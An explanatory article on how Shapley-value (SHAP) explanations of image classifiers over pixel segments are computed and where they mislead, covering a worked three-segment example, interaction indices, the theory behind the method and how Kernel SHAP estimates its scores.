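# Shapley-value explanations of image classifiers over pixel segments: how they are computed and where they mislead

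## What a segment-level explanation of an image is

A segment-level explanation of an image classifier gives each region of a single image a number that describes how much the region raised or lowered the classifier's score for a chosen class. The regions are called segments, or superpixels when a clustering algorithm draws them. To get the numbers, a program hides the segments in many combinations and records how the score changes. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used family of methods for computing these numbers, and also the name of the software that implements them. These methods are meant to give each segment its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory, which here is the average change in the score when the segment is revealed, taken over all the orders in which the segments could be revealed.

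People want such explanations because a classifier's accuracy reveals little about why it labelled a particular picture as it did. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or something light at the bottom of the frame, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanation, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing which segments the predictions depended on, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

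The students answered the same questions twice, with no comparison group, so part of the change may come from having a second look. The maps also came from LIME, an earlier method that hides segments just as SHAP does but fits the scores differently. The result very likely carries over to SHAP for a fault this obvious, but it may not for finer judgements about which region matters more.

### What the classifier puts out

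An image classifier takes an image and returns one number for each class. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) writes it as a function f from images to lists of K numbers, where K is the number of classes. These numbers are logits, raw scores that can be any real number, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. Many classifiers then apply a softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them, giving K probabilities that add up to 1. "Class score" can mean either the logit or the probability, and the choice affects the explanation.

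Suppose a classifier knows three classes and gives strawberry a logit of 4, apple 3 and fig 1. The probabilities are then 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. If hiding a piece of the apple lowers the apple logit to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probability of strawberry rises to 0.909. That piece of apple therefore has no effect on the strawberry logit but lowers the strawberry probability. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, found the same effect in a photograph for which a network's three top classes were all subspecies of elephant. Maps for the three classes looked much alike when drawn from the scores before the softmax. Maps drawn from the probabilities differed, and showed that the ears distinguished the top class from the other two. Their method replaces patches of the image with sampled content and does not compute Shapley values,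 but the effect comes from the softmax, so it also occurs when SHAP is used to explain probabilities.

An explanation of one prediction uses a fixed image and class. A coalition, S, is a set of segments left visible while all the others are hidden. Masking replaces everything outside S with some filling, called the background, to produce the masked image. The value function v(S) is the classifier's output for the chosen class on that masked image. The class stays the same even when the classifier would give the masked image another label, as *Seeing Through Distractions* specifies.

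The explanation itself is a much simpler function that imitates v. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

where each z is 1 if its segment is visible and 0 if it is hidden, φ₀ is the output with every segment hidden, and the other φs are the scores of the segments. With every z set to 1, the sum has to equal the classifier's real output for the untouched image. So an explanation in this sense divides up a number. It does not describe what the network computes on the way to that number.

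Each class gets its own explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues gave Google's Inception network a picture for which its top three predictions were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21), and LIME produced a separate set of segments for each. The guitar was acoustic, but the segments for electric guitar included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that the presence or absence of particular segments cannot explain why a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture.

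### Why segments and not single pixels

A network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels receives 50,176 pixels, each of which could be visible or hidden. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, count 2 to the power H × W possible masks for an image of height H and width W, and note that a larger space of masks takes more samples to estimate anything well. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), grouping the pixels reduces the number of units from thousands to a few hundred while keeping the important outlines of objects. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that nobody can make sense of a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can see every weight.

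Another reason to explain segments rather than single pixels is that hiding one pixel has a small and erratic effect. The reason usually given is that it changes almost nothing, but Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised to find a measurable effect on the prediction when they removed single pixels from images shown to AlexNet, an early deep network. It was hard to see, however, which parts of the picture supported the class and which counted against it. Patches of 10 by 10 pixels gave readable maps, and very large patches gave blurred ones. Petsiuk and colleagues add that masking pixels independently of one another can change the output sharply for reasons that have little to do with what the picture shows.

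Single pixels can serve as the units of explanation when images are tiny. Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with LIME on handwritten digits, with LIME set to treat single pixels as its units, and used 50,000 samples for each method. For photographs, segments are the practical choice, but every pixel in a segment gets the same score, so a segment that straddles the edge of an object cannot show which side mattered. Petsiuk and colleagues criticize LIME for this, and the criticism applies to any method that scores whole segments, including SHAP. One way around this is to have a detection model draw the segments. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) does this for models that take both images and text, with one segment per detected object.

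### The procedure on one photograph

The SHAP project published a notebook (a document that mixes text with runnable code) that demonstrates the whole procedure in a few lines of code. Jupyter's notebook viewer lists it among the project's examples as *ImageNet VGG16 Model with Keras*. VGG16 is a 16-layer network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The notebook applies the procedure to a photograph of an apple and strawberries in the following steps.

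1. Cluster the pixels. The demonstration asks SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour, for 50 segments. SLIC treats the figure as a target: according to the documentation of DIANNA, a software package that also runs Kernel SHAP on images, the number that comes back may be smaller.
2. Draw coalitions. Each coalition is a row of 50 ones and zeros, a one for every segment that stays visible.
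3. Build the masked images. For each coalition the program copies the photograph and paints the hidden segments white. White is the background here, and a different filling could give different scores.
4. Query the classifier. VGG16 receives the masked images, 1,000 in all, and returns its probabilities. Since each query returns a probability for every class, the same 1,000 queries serve for a map of "strawberry" and for a map of any other class.
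5. Compute one score per segment. Kernel SHAP, the routine that the demonstration uses, fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the probability from the ones and zeros. The fitted coefficients are its estimates of the Shapley values.
6. Colour the map. The program tints each segment according to its score, and the result is the attribution map.

The colours in such maps have no fixed meaning, so readers have to check the legend. In a medical example, Ribeiro and colleagues use green for evidence supporting the prediction and red for evidence against it, while Zintgraf and colleagues use red for supporting evidence and blue for opposing evidence.

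Segments are hidden in combinations because hiding them one at a time, though it would take only 50 queries, can miss segments that matter. Suppose that two segments each show enough of a strawberry for the classifier to recognize it. Hiding either one barely changes the probability, because the other is still visible, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Ribeiro and colleagues ran into this problem with text. They trained decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, so that they knew which words the trees used, and then tried to recover those words. Removing one word at a time worked badly, since a single removal often had no effect on the prediction. LIME, which removes random combinations of words, recovered over 90% of the words the trees used, on average. Kernel SHAP also samples combinations, so it has the same advantage, but the 90% figure is for LIME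 on text.

Fifty segments allow 2 to the power 50 coalitions, a little over a quadrillion, and the demonstration uses roughly one in a trillion of them. Its scores are therefore estimates, and a second run with other coalitions could give somewhat different ones. The demonstration shows that the procedure runs and produces a plausible-looking picture, but it does not test whether the coloured segments are the ones VGG16 relied on.

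The recipe is still in use. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) applies it to 100 images, with 250 requested SLIC segments and 5,000 samples for each image. That is 20 samples per requested segment, the same ratio as in the demonstration, although the number of possible coalitions is vastly greater. However, most of the classifier examples now listed in SHAP's *Image examples* instead use the Partition explainer, which works with regions nested inside larger regions.

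### Where the method comes from

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player. He considered games in which players can form coalitions, each of which can secure a certain amount, and showed that exactly one answer satisfies three simple axioms. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described that answer as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

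One of his examples is a market in gloves. Two people have a right glove each and a third has a left glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. The owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. Either right glove can replace the other, but both owners still get a share. The two strawberry segments are in a similar position. For images, the segments are the players and the class score is the money, so v(S) is the class score when only the segments in S are visible.

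Statisticians and computer scientists had applied Shapley values to predictive models before SHAP, and Lundberg and Lee list three such methods. Superpixel masking came from LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016 and that does not use game theory. LIME greys out random sets of superpixels, runs the classifier on each masked image and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to masked images that stay close to the original.

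Lundberg and Lee connected the two lines of work in 2017. They showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the additive form given above, and that within this form only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions they thought any explanation should meet. Two of these are that the scores add up to the model's actual output, and that a segment's score does not fall if the model changes so that the segment contributes at least as much as before, whichever other segments are visible. LIME used weights chosen by rule of thumb, and with those weights the regression does not return Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that do, which gave them Kernel SHAP.

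SHAP builds on LIME, and the two methods share some steps, so a study of LIME also applies to SHAP when it examines how segments are drawn or how a classifier reacts to grey patches. Findings about LIME's scores depend on the weights LIME uses, so they may not hold for SHAP and need to be checked separately.

### How researchers grade an attribution map

No one has a list of the segments a large network uses, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two tests that many others have adopted, the deletion test and the insertion test. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, most important first, and plots the probability of the class against the share of pixels removed. With a good map, the probability falls early, so the area under the curve is small. For example, if the probability runs 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as successive quarters of the image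 are removed, the area is about 0.23. A worse map might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, for an area of about 0.54. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. For maps of segments, both tests can hide or reveal a whole segment at a time.

Other tests compare the map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the highlighted region and the outlined object share, divided by the total area they cover together. If a highlighted region of 300 pixels and an object of 500 pixels overlap in 200, the IoU is 200/600, or one third. The pointing game is cruder and checks only whether the highest-scoring point falls inside the box around the object.

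The two kinds of test can disagree, as Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate with a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier predicts "car" partly because of the road, a faithful map should highlight the road, which lowers its score when it is compared with the outline of the car. A high IoU shows that the map matches a person's judgment of where the object is. IoU would have been the wrong test for the husky classifier, because its most faithful map highlights the snow.

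## The Shapley value of a segment

In an invented example, a classifier gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.95 for a photograph of a dog on a lawn. The photograph has three segments: the dog's head (A), its body (B) and the grass (C). Three segments form only eight coalitions, so a program can compute the whole value function v by running the classifier on the masked image for each coalition.

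| Visible segments | v, the probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| A | 0.65 |
| B | 0.45 |
| C | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.75 |
| B and C | 0.55 |
| A, B and C | 0.95 |

### The average over orders

The marginal contribution of a segment i to a coalition S that doesn't include it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in v when i joins S. The head adds 0.60 when nothing else is visible (0.65 − 0.05), 0.40 next to the body (0.85 − 0.45), 0.70 next to the grass (0.75 − 0.05), and 0.40 when both are visible (0.95 − 0.55). An attribution map shows one number per segment, so these four contributions must be combined into one.

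The Shapley value does this by averaging over the orders in which the segments could be revealed. Three segments have six orders.

| Order of revealing | Head (A) | Body (B) | Grass (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B, A, C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.517 | 0.317 | 0.067 |

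In each order, the segments' contributions add up to 0.90, because the probability always starts at 0.05 and ends at 0.95. Their averages therefore also add up to 0.90, apart from rounding.

Fifty segments have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, but many of them repeat the same marginal contribution. The head comes first in two of the six orders above, for instance, and adds 0.60 both times. Collecting the repeats gives the usual formula, in which M is the number of segments and |S| the number of segments in S:

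φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out segment i. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in S come before i. The segments before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (M − |S| − 1)! ways, out of M! orders in total. With three segments, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single segment and 1/3 for the pair. The head's Shapley value is then 0.60/3 + 0.40/6 + 0.70/6 + 0.40/3 = 0.517, as before.

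These weights add up to the same total for every coalition size. With 50 segments, the single case in which no other segment is visible gets a fiftieth of the total weight, the same as all the coalitions of 24 other segments combined, of which there are more than 60 trillion. The classifier's output on almost empty and almost complete images therefore has a large effect on a segment's score.

### Hiding a segment, showing it alone, and averaging

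There are simpler ways to turn v into one number per segment. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which sets out many explanation methods in a common notation, describes two that use a single marginal contribution each. One measures how far v falls when only the segment in question is hidden. The other measures how far v rises when only that segment is visible. The paper also discusses the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every coalition the same weight. The four measures give these scores for the dog:

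| Measure | Head | Body | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in v from hiding only this segment | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Rise in v from showing only this segment | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.525 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| Shapley value | 0.517 | 0.317 | 0.067 | 0.90 |

All four rank the head first and the grass last, but the numbers measure different things. Hiding a segment measures how much the classifier's score falls when every other segment is visible, while showing it alone measures how much the score rises when no other segment is. The grass scores 0.10 on one measure and 0 on the other, and both values are correct.

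The Shapley value averages over both situations and everything in between, so it does not predict the outcome of either experiment. The head's Shapley value is 0.517, for example, but covering the head lowers the probability by only 0.40. The two simple measures also mislead when segments depend on one another. Hiding segments one at a time undervalues those that carry the same information, such as the two strawberry segments, while showing them one at a time misses those that help only in combination with others, such as the grass.

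The Shapley value differs from the other three measures in the last column's sums. According to *Explaining by Removing*, the other measures share several of its formal properties, such as treating interchangeable segments alike and giving nothing to a segment that never changes v. But their scores don't generally add up to the total change in v, a property game theorists call efficiency when it holds. Efficiency matters for dividing up the 0.90, but much less for finding out only what happens when the head is hidden.

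### Why the grass scores above zero

The grass alone does not change v, yet its Shapley value is 0.067. We can see why by splitting v into the effects of single segments and the extra effects of groups. Game theorists call these pieces Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. A group's dividend is the rise in v that the group produces, minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it.

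The head alone raises v by 0.60 from its starting value of 0.05, the body alone by 0.40 and the grass alone by 0, and these increases are their dividends. Head and body together raise v by 0.80, which is 0.20 less than the sum of their separate effects, so the pair has a dividend of −0.20. The body adds less new evidence when the head is already visible. Head and grass together raise v by 0.70, or 0.10 more than the head alone, and the grass adds the same 0.10 to the body, so both pairs have a dividend of 0.10. These six dividends add up to 1.00, but all three segments together raise v by only 0.90, so the full group has a dividend of −0.10.

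The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its group, as *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* explains. The three scores are then:

- head: 0.60 − 0.20/2 + 0.10/2 − 0.10/3 = 0.517
- body: 0.40 − 0.20/2 + 0.10/2 − 0.10/3 = 0.317
- grass: 0 + 0.10/2 + 0.10/2 − 0.10/3 = 0.067

So the grass's score comes entirely from what it adds to the head and the body. The equal split is open to question. The value function can't show whether the grass merely assists the head, which could justify giving the head more than half of their joint effect, because the extra 0.10 appears only when both are visible. Redundancy is also split equally. The overlap between head and body lowers each one's score by 0.10, which is a sixth of the head's value alone and a quarter of the body's.

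A segment that never changes v scores exactly zero. A segment that does change v can also score zero, because its contributions can cancel. For example, the grass would score zero if it raised v by 0.10 when added to the head alone, lowered v by 0.10 when added to the body alone, and had no effect otherwise.

### Three properties and a theorem

Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley value by three properties they require of an additive explanation. One of these, local accuracy, means that φ₀ and the scores add up to the classifier's output. For the dog, φ₀ is 0.05 and the three scores sum to 0.90, which together equal the classifier's output of 0.95 for the untouched photograph.

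Missingness requires that any feature absent from the input being explained get a score of zero. This makes no difference for an ordinary photograph, since every segment is present in the original. Missingness is easy to confuse with another rule that Shapley values also satisfy, which gives a score of zero to any segment that has no effect on the classifier's output.

Consistency is the rule that a segment's score must not fall if the classifier changes and none of the segment's contributions shrink. Suppose retraining adds 0.03 to v whenever the grass is visible and changes nothing else. The grass then contributes 0.03 more to every coalition. Its Shapley value rises from 0.067 to 0.097, and the scores of the head and body stay the same.

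Lundberg and Lee's theorem, that only the Shapley values have all three properties, rests on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young. Young's theorem also requires symmetry, meaning that players who contribute equally to every coalition receive equal amounts. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out because they believed it followed from consistency in their setting.

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows by counterexample that this does not follow. The counterexample hides the features in one fixed order and scores each by the resulting drop in the model's output. In the dog example, hiding the head first lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, hiding the body next lowers it to 0.05, and hiding the grass leaves it there. The scores are 0.40, 0.50 and 0. They add up to 0.90, so local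 accuracy holds, and each is a single marginal contribution, so consistency holds too. But the body now ranks above the head only because the head was hidden first.

Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley values are the only solution once symmetry is added. The gap does not affect the scores that SHAP is meant to compute, since the Shapley formula favours no order. But it does invalidate Lundberg and Lee's conclusion that any additive method that departs from Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, because the fixed-order scores violate neither.

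The formula in the 2017 paper's theorem is wrong because it sums over coalitions that include the segment but uses the weights for coalitions that exclude it. Van Batenburg gives a case in which the resulting scores add up to 1 instead of 2. An earlier equation in the paper uses the correct weights.

### What the theorem leaves open

Lundberg and Lee's theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", the rule that turns a row of ones and zeros into a masked image. In van Batenburg's illustration, the rule cuts a black-and-white picture into four quarters and paints the hidden ones black, so 0, 1, 1, 0 stands for the picture with its first and last quarters blacked out. Someone has to choose both the segments and the background before the value function is defined, and the theorem provides no basis for either choice. The players can be superpixels, square patches, proposed objects or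 object outlines, as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes, and the formula works equally well for all of them.

The dog example shows that the scores depend on how hidden segments are filled and how the segments are drawn. If the program paints hidden segments a flat green that the classifier treats exactly like grass, hiding the grass makes no difference, and the head alone reaches 0.75, as it did before with the grass visible. The Shapley values become 0.55 for the head, 0.35 for the body and 0 for the grass. The photograph and the classifier are unchanged, and both sets of scores have all the properties in the theorem. With the original fill, if the head and body form one segment, the dog gets 0.85 and the grass 0.05.

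The scale of the output is also part of v, and it can be something other than logits or probabilities. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) uses the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, which stretches differences close to 0 and 1. For the dog, this raises the grass's share of the total from 7.4% to 9.3%, mainly because it gives more weight to the step from 0.85 to 0.95.

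*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes that the variety of value functions in use makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". In one demonstration, a linear model predicted the progress of diabetes from ten measurements per patient but did not use seven of them. When a fixed value replaced each missing measurement, those seven scored zero. When v(S) was instead the average prediction for patients with similar values of the visible measurements, the seven received nonzero scores. Scores for image segments also depend on v, although the size of the effect in this tabular example does not carry over to images.

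"Meaningless" seems too strong, because once there are good reasons for a particular v, the theorem (with symmetry added) still rules out every other additive summary with the required properties. The theorem cannot supply those reasons. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based explanations.

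They distinguish three common ways to handle missing segments. A program can replace them with one fixed reference, average the model's output over many references, or average it over the likely contents of the missing segments given the visible ones. Painting segments white is an example of the first method. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the third and treat simpler replacements as approximations. Two maps can therefore both be called SHAP but divide up different quantities.

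### Interaction values

Even for a fixed v, very different classifiers can produce the same map. Suppose a second classifier adds 0.517 for the head, 0.317 for the body and 0.067 for the grass, whatever else is visible. Its Shapley values are identical to those of the dog classifier. Yet showing only the grass raises its output by 0.067 but leaves the dog classifier's output unchanged.

The Shapley interaction index brings out the difference. It gives a number to each pair of segments i and j, starting from this quantity, which *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) states along with the weights for averaging it:

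Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

This is the amount by which the joint effect of the two segments exceeds the sum of their separate effects when the segments in S are already visible. The index averages this excess over all coalitions S that contain neither segment, with weights |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)!. With three segments, each pair has two such coalitions, each with a weight of one half. For head and body, the excess is −0.20 with the grass hidden and −0.30 with it visible, so the index is −0.25. For head and grass, the excess is 0.10 with the body hidden and 0 with it visible, so the index is 0.05. The index for body and grass is also 0.05. In the imagined additive classifier, all three indices are zero.

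Sumiyasu and colleagues define the same index in a way that may be easier to picture. When the head and body are treated as one segment, its Shapley value is 0.85. The head's value is 0.65 when the body is always hidden, and the body's is 0.45 when the head is always hidden. The index is the joint value minus the sum of the other two, which is −0.25.

A positive index means that two segments contribute more together than separately. A negative index is harder to interpret because it can come from redundancy or from conflict (*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, 2026). For example, in an image with only two segments, v might be 0.05 with both hidden, 0.65 with only the head visible, 0.45 with only the body visible and 0.65 with both visible. The index is then −0.40, because the body adds nothing once the head is visible. If the second segment is instead a cat's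 face that gives 0.05 alone and lowers the head's 0.65 to 0.25, the index is again −0.40. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the values of v themselves.

Redundancy also means that the segments with the highest Shapley values may not form the best set. Sumiyasu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a set of numbers is worth the sum of its distinct values, so a repeated number adds nothing. With the numbers 8, 8 and 3, the Shapley values are 4, 4 and 3. The two 8s are worth only 8 together, while an 8 and the 3 are worth 11.

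They found a similar problem in photographs. In a photograph of a duck on the sea, the patches with the highest Shapley values all lay on the duck, while their own method, which takes interactions into account, also picked patches of sea. They then tested the method on ImageNet photographs that the classifier labelled correctly when it saw them whole. With only 4% of the patches visible, the classifier got 90% of the photographs right when the patches were chosen by their method, and 25% when they were chosen by Shapley value. The comparison favours their method because at each step it adds the patch that raises the classifier's confidence most, which is close to what the test measures. Still, the result shows that ranking by Shapley value can be a poor way to choose a small set of regions. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) likewise warns that, for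 models that locate objects, choosing patches by Shapley value alone may overlook scenery that assists the detection.

In models that take both images and text, interactions can link a region of the image to a word. *MultiSHAP* (2025) maps these interactions for models that answer questions about images. In one example about breakfast, the word "plates" interacted most strongly with the parts of the image that showed plates. In another, interactions between context words and unrelated patches made the model highly confident, while the subject of the question contributed little. These two examples do not show how often either pattern occurs.

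In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured the strength of interactions between single pixels, ignoring their sign, in 100 handwritten digits and 100 small photographs. Pixels on the edge of an object interacted most with nearby pixels of the same object, and interactions weakened with distance. If the same holds for larger photographs, grouping neighbouring pixels puts many of the strongest interactions inside segments, where comparing segments cannot reveal them.

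*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* applies a related measure to SLIC segments. Its main example is a photograph of a brown bear divided into 247 segments, with a blend of 50 random images as the background. The measure splits each segment's Shapley value into parts attributable to each of the other segments. Of the ten segments with the highest Shapley values, seven lay on the bear's shoulders. A selection that took pairwise synergies into account spread the ten more widely. Its total Shapley value was 27% lower, but the synergies among its members were 67% lower. The new selection therefore overlaps less, but these figures don't establish whether its ten regions would be better at making the classifier recognize a bear. The extra detail also takes a lot of computation, since 247 segments form 30,381 pairs. Every 1,000 samples took about an hour on a supercomputer.

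## How Kernel SHAP estimates the scores

The dog photograph needed only eight queries. For a photograph with 50 segments, a computer that classified 1,000 masked images a second would need about 36,000 years to get through all the coalitions. Kernel SHAP uses only about a thousand of them, because it turns the averaging of marginal contributions into a regression that can be fitted to a sample of coalitions.

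### The regression and its weights

Kernel SHAP looks for the additive function g that comes closest to v. For each coalition it takes the difference between v(S) and the sum of φ₀ and the scores of the visible segments, squares it, and multiplies the square by a weight. The best scores are those that make the total smallest. Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the Shapley values if a coalition of s segments has the weight

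w(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where M is the number of segments and C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The formula divides by zero when every segment is hidden (s = 0) or visible (s = M), so these two coalitions have infinite weight. A program handles them as constraints: φ₀ must equal v with everything hidden, and the scores must add up to the total rise in v.

The dog example has three segments, so w(1) = 2/(3 · 1 · 2) and w(2) = 2/(3 · 2 · 1), and all six remaining coalitions have a weight of 1/3. The table compares the rise in v above its starting value of 0.05 with two fits, one without the constraint on the sum and one with it.

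| Visible segments | Rise in v | Fit without the sum constraint | Fit with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (head) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.517 |
| B (body) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.317 |
| C (grass) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.833 |
| A and C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.583 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.383 |

The first three rows give the scores. Without the constraint, they are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, which add up to 1.00, although v rises by only 0.90 in total. Because the weights treat all segments alike, imposing the constraint lowers each score by a third of the 0.10 surplus. The resulting scores are 0.517, 0.317 and 0.067, the same values found earlier by averaging over the six orders.

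Lundberg and Lee link the two calculations by noting that a Shapley value is a difference of means and that least squares finds means. For the head, the weighted average of v is 0.800 over the coalitions that include it and 0.283 over those that don't, a difference of 0.517. The last column of the table shows that the fit is poor for several coalitions, even though the regression used all of them, because no additive function can reproduce the interactions between the segments.

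### LIME's weights on the same photograph

LIME fits the same kind of function with different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues give a masked image the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses. If D² is the number of hidden segments, σ can be chosen so that each hidden segment halves the weight. The untouched dog photograph then has weight 1, an image with one segment hidden has 1/2, one with two hidden has 1/4, and the blank image has 1/8.

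A regression on all eight images with these weights gives the head 0.489, the body 0.289 and the grass 0.089, with a starting value of 0.109. These add up to 0.976, but the classifier's output is 0.95. So the fit violates local accuracy, and more queries would not help, since it already uses every coalition. (LIME also adds a penalty that favours simple explanations. Lundberg and Lee's theorem requires that penalty to be zero.)

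The difference grows with the number of segments. With 50 segments, Kernel SHAP gives an image with one segment visible the same weight as an image with one segment hidden, while the halving rule gives the second image about 280 trillion times the weight of the first. The halving rule suits LIME's aim of describing the classifier near the original image, but we can infer little about how quickly Kernel SHAP's scores stabilize from how quickly LIME's do.

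### A thousand queries for fifty segments

With 50 segments, the kernel spreads its weight very unevenly.

| Number of visible segments | Coalitions | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 49 | 100 | 22.8% |
| 2 or 48 | 2,450 | 11.6% |
| 3 or 47 | 39,200 | 7.9% |
| 4 to 46 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 57.7% |

A program limited to 1,000 queries can run all 100 coalitions in the first row, which covers about 23% of the weight without sampling error. The remaining 900 queries are too few for the 2,450 coalitions in the second row, so the program uses them for a random sample. To draw each coalition, it picks a size with a probability proportional to that size's share of the weight, then picks that many segments at random. On average, about 136 of the 900 coalitions will have 2 or 48 visible segments, and only about 10 will have 25, out of 126 trillion possible coalitions of that size.

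This method samples coalitions in proportion to their kernel weights, so the sampled images all count equally in the regression. Covert and Lee (2020) describe this form in *Improving KernelSHAP*, though they draw every coalition at random instead of setting the smallest and largest aside. They also show that each segment is visible in half of the draws on average, whatever the number of segments. Each query therefore helps to estimate all 50 scores. Revealing the segments one by one in random orders would instead take 49 new queries per order, so a thousand queries would cover about 20 orders and give about 20 marginal contributions per segment.

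The sampling error comes from interactions between segments. As Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values*, the regression would recover the scores exactly if v were additive and the masks varied enough to tell the segments apart. When segments overlap or depend on one another, g doesn't match most of the sampled values exactly, and a different sample would produce different errors and change the scores. Two photographs with the same number of segments can therefore need very different sampling budgets.

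### How fast the error shrinks

An estimate can be wrong because it is consistently too high or too low (bias) or because it varies from sample to sample (variance). Covert and Lee separated the two by estimating the scores for one prediction 250 times, using a model of census data, and found that nearly all the error was variance. They also built a provably unbiased version of Kernel SHAP, but on four tabular datasets it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the ordinary version to reach the same accuracy.

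Mayer and Wüthrich observe that Kernel SHAP always has some chance of drawing masks too alike to determine the scores. The regression then has no single solution, so its expected value is not defined. Sarpong and Commey therefore slightly overstate the case when they describe Kernel SHAP as equal to the exact Shapley values in expectation. With 1,000 queries and 50 segments, this matters much less than the variance.

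Covert and Lee proved that the variance of the unbiased version falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. They observed the same rate for ordinary Kernel SHAP in experiments, and Mayer and Wüthrich later proved it for large samples. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many queries.

Another way to improve the estimates, which takes less computation, is to draw masks in complementary pairs, so that each sampled coalition is followed by the one that shows exactly the segments the first one hid. In the dog example, revealing only the head raises v by 0.60, and hiding only the head lowers v by 0.40. The two images needed to measure these changes, one with the head alone and one with everything but the head, are complements. The 0.60 includes none of the head's interactions with the body and the grass, while the 0.40 includes all of them. A Shapley value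 includes half of each pairwise interaction, so the average of the two changes, 0.50, accounts for those interactions correctly. It differs from the true value of 0.517 only because the three segments together have a small effect beyond their pairwise interactions.

Mayer and Wüthrich proved that if v contains no interactions among three or more segments, paired Kernel SHAP returns the exact Shapley values from M − 1 suitably different masks and their complements. For 50 segments, that means 98 masked images, plus the blank image and the original. A deep network is unlikely to meet this condition, but the closer v comes to meeting it, the more pairing helps.

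In Covert and Lee's experiments, pairing reduced the number of samples by a factor of 9 on average. The factor was between 7 and 14 on three of the data sets but only 2.5 on the fourth, which had 100 genes as its features. That data set is the closest to a segmented photograph in number of features, though the model was a logistic regression, not an image network. Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that pairing never increases the variance in large samples. However, they compare n pairs with n single masks, and the pairs take twice as many queries, so the proof does not guarantee a gain for the same computing time.

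The same paper compares paired Kernel SHAP with a method that reveals the segments in a random order and then in the reverse order. In an artificial game with ten players, the second method had the smaller error per sample. But each of its samples takes 20 evaluations of v, while a paired Kernel SHAP sample takes two, and for the same number of evaluations Kernel SHAP had the smaller error.

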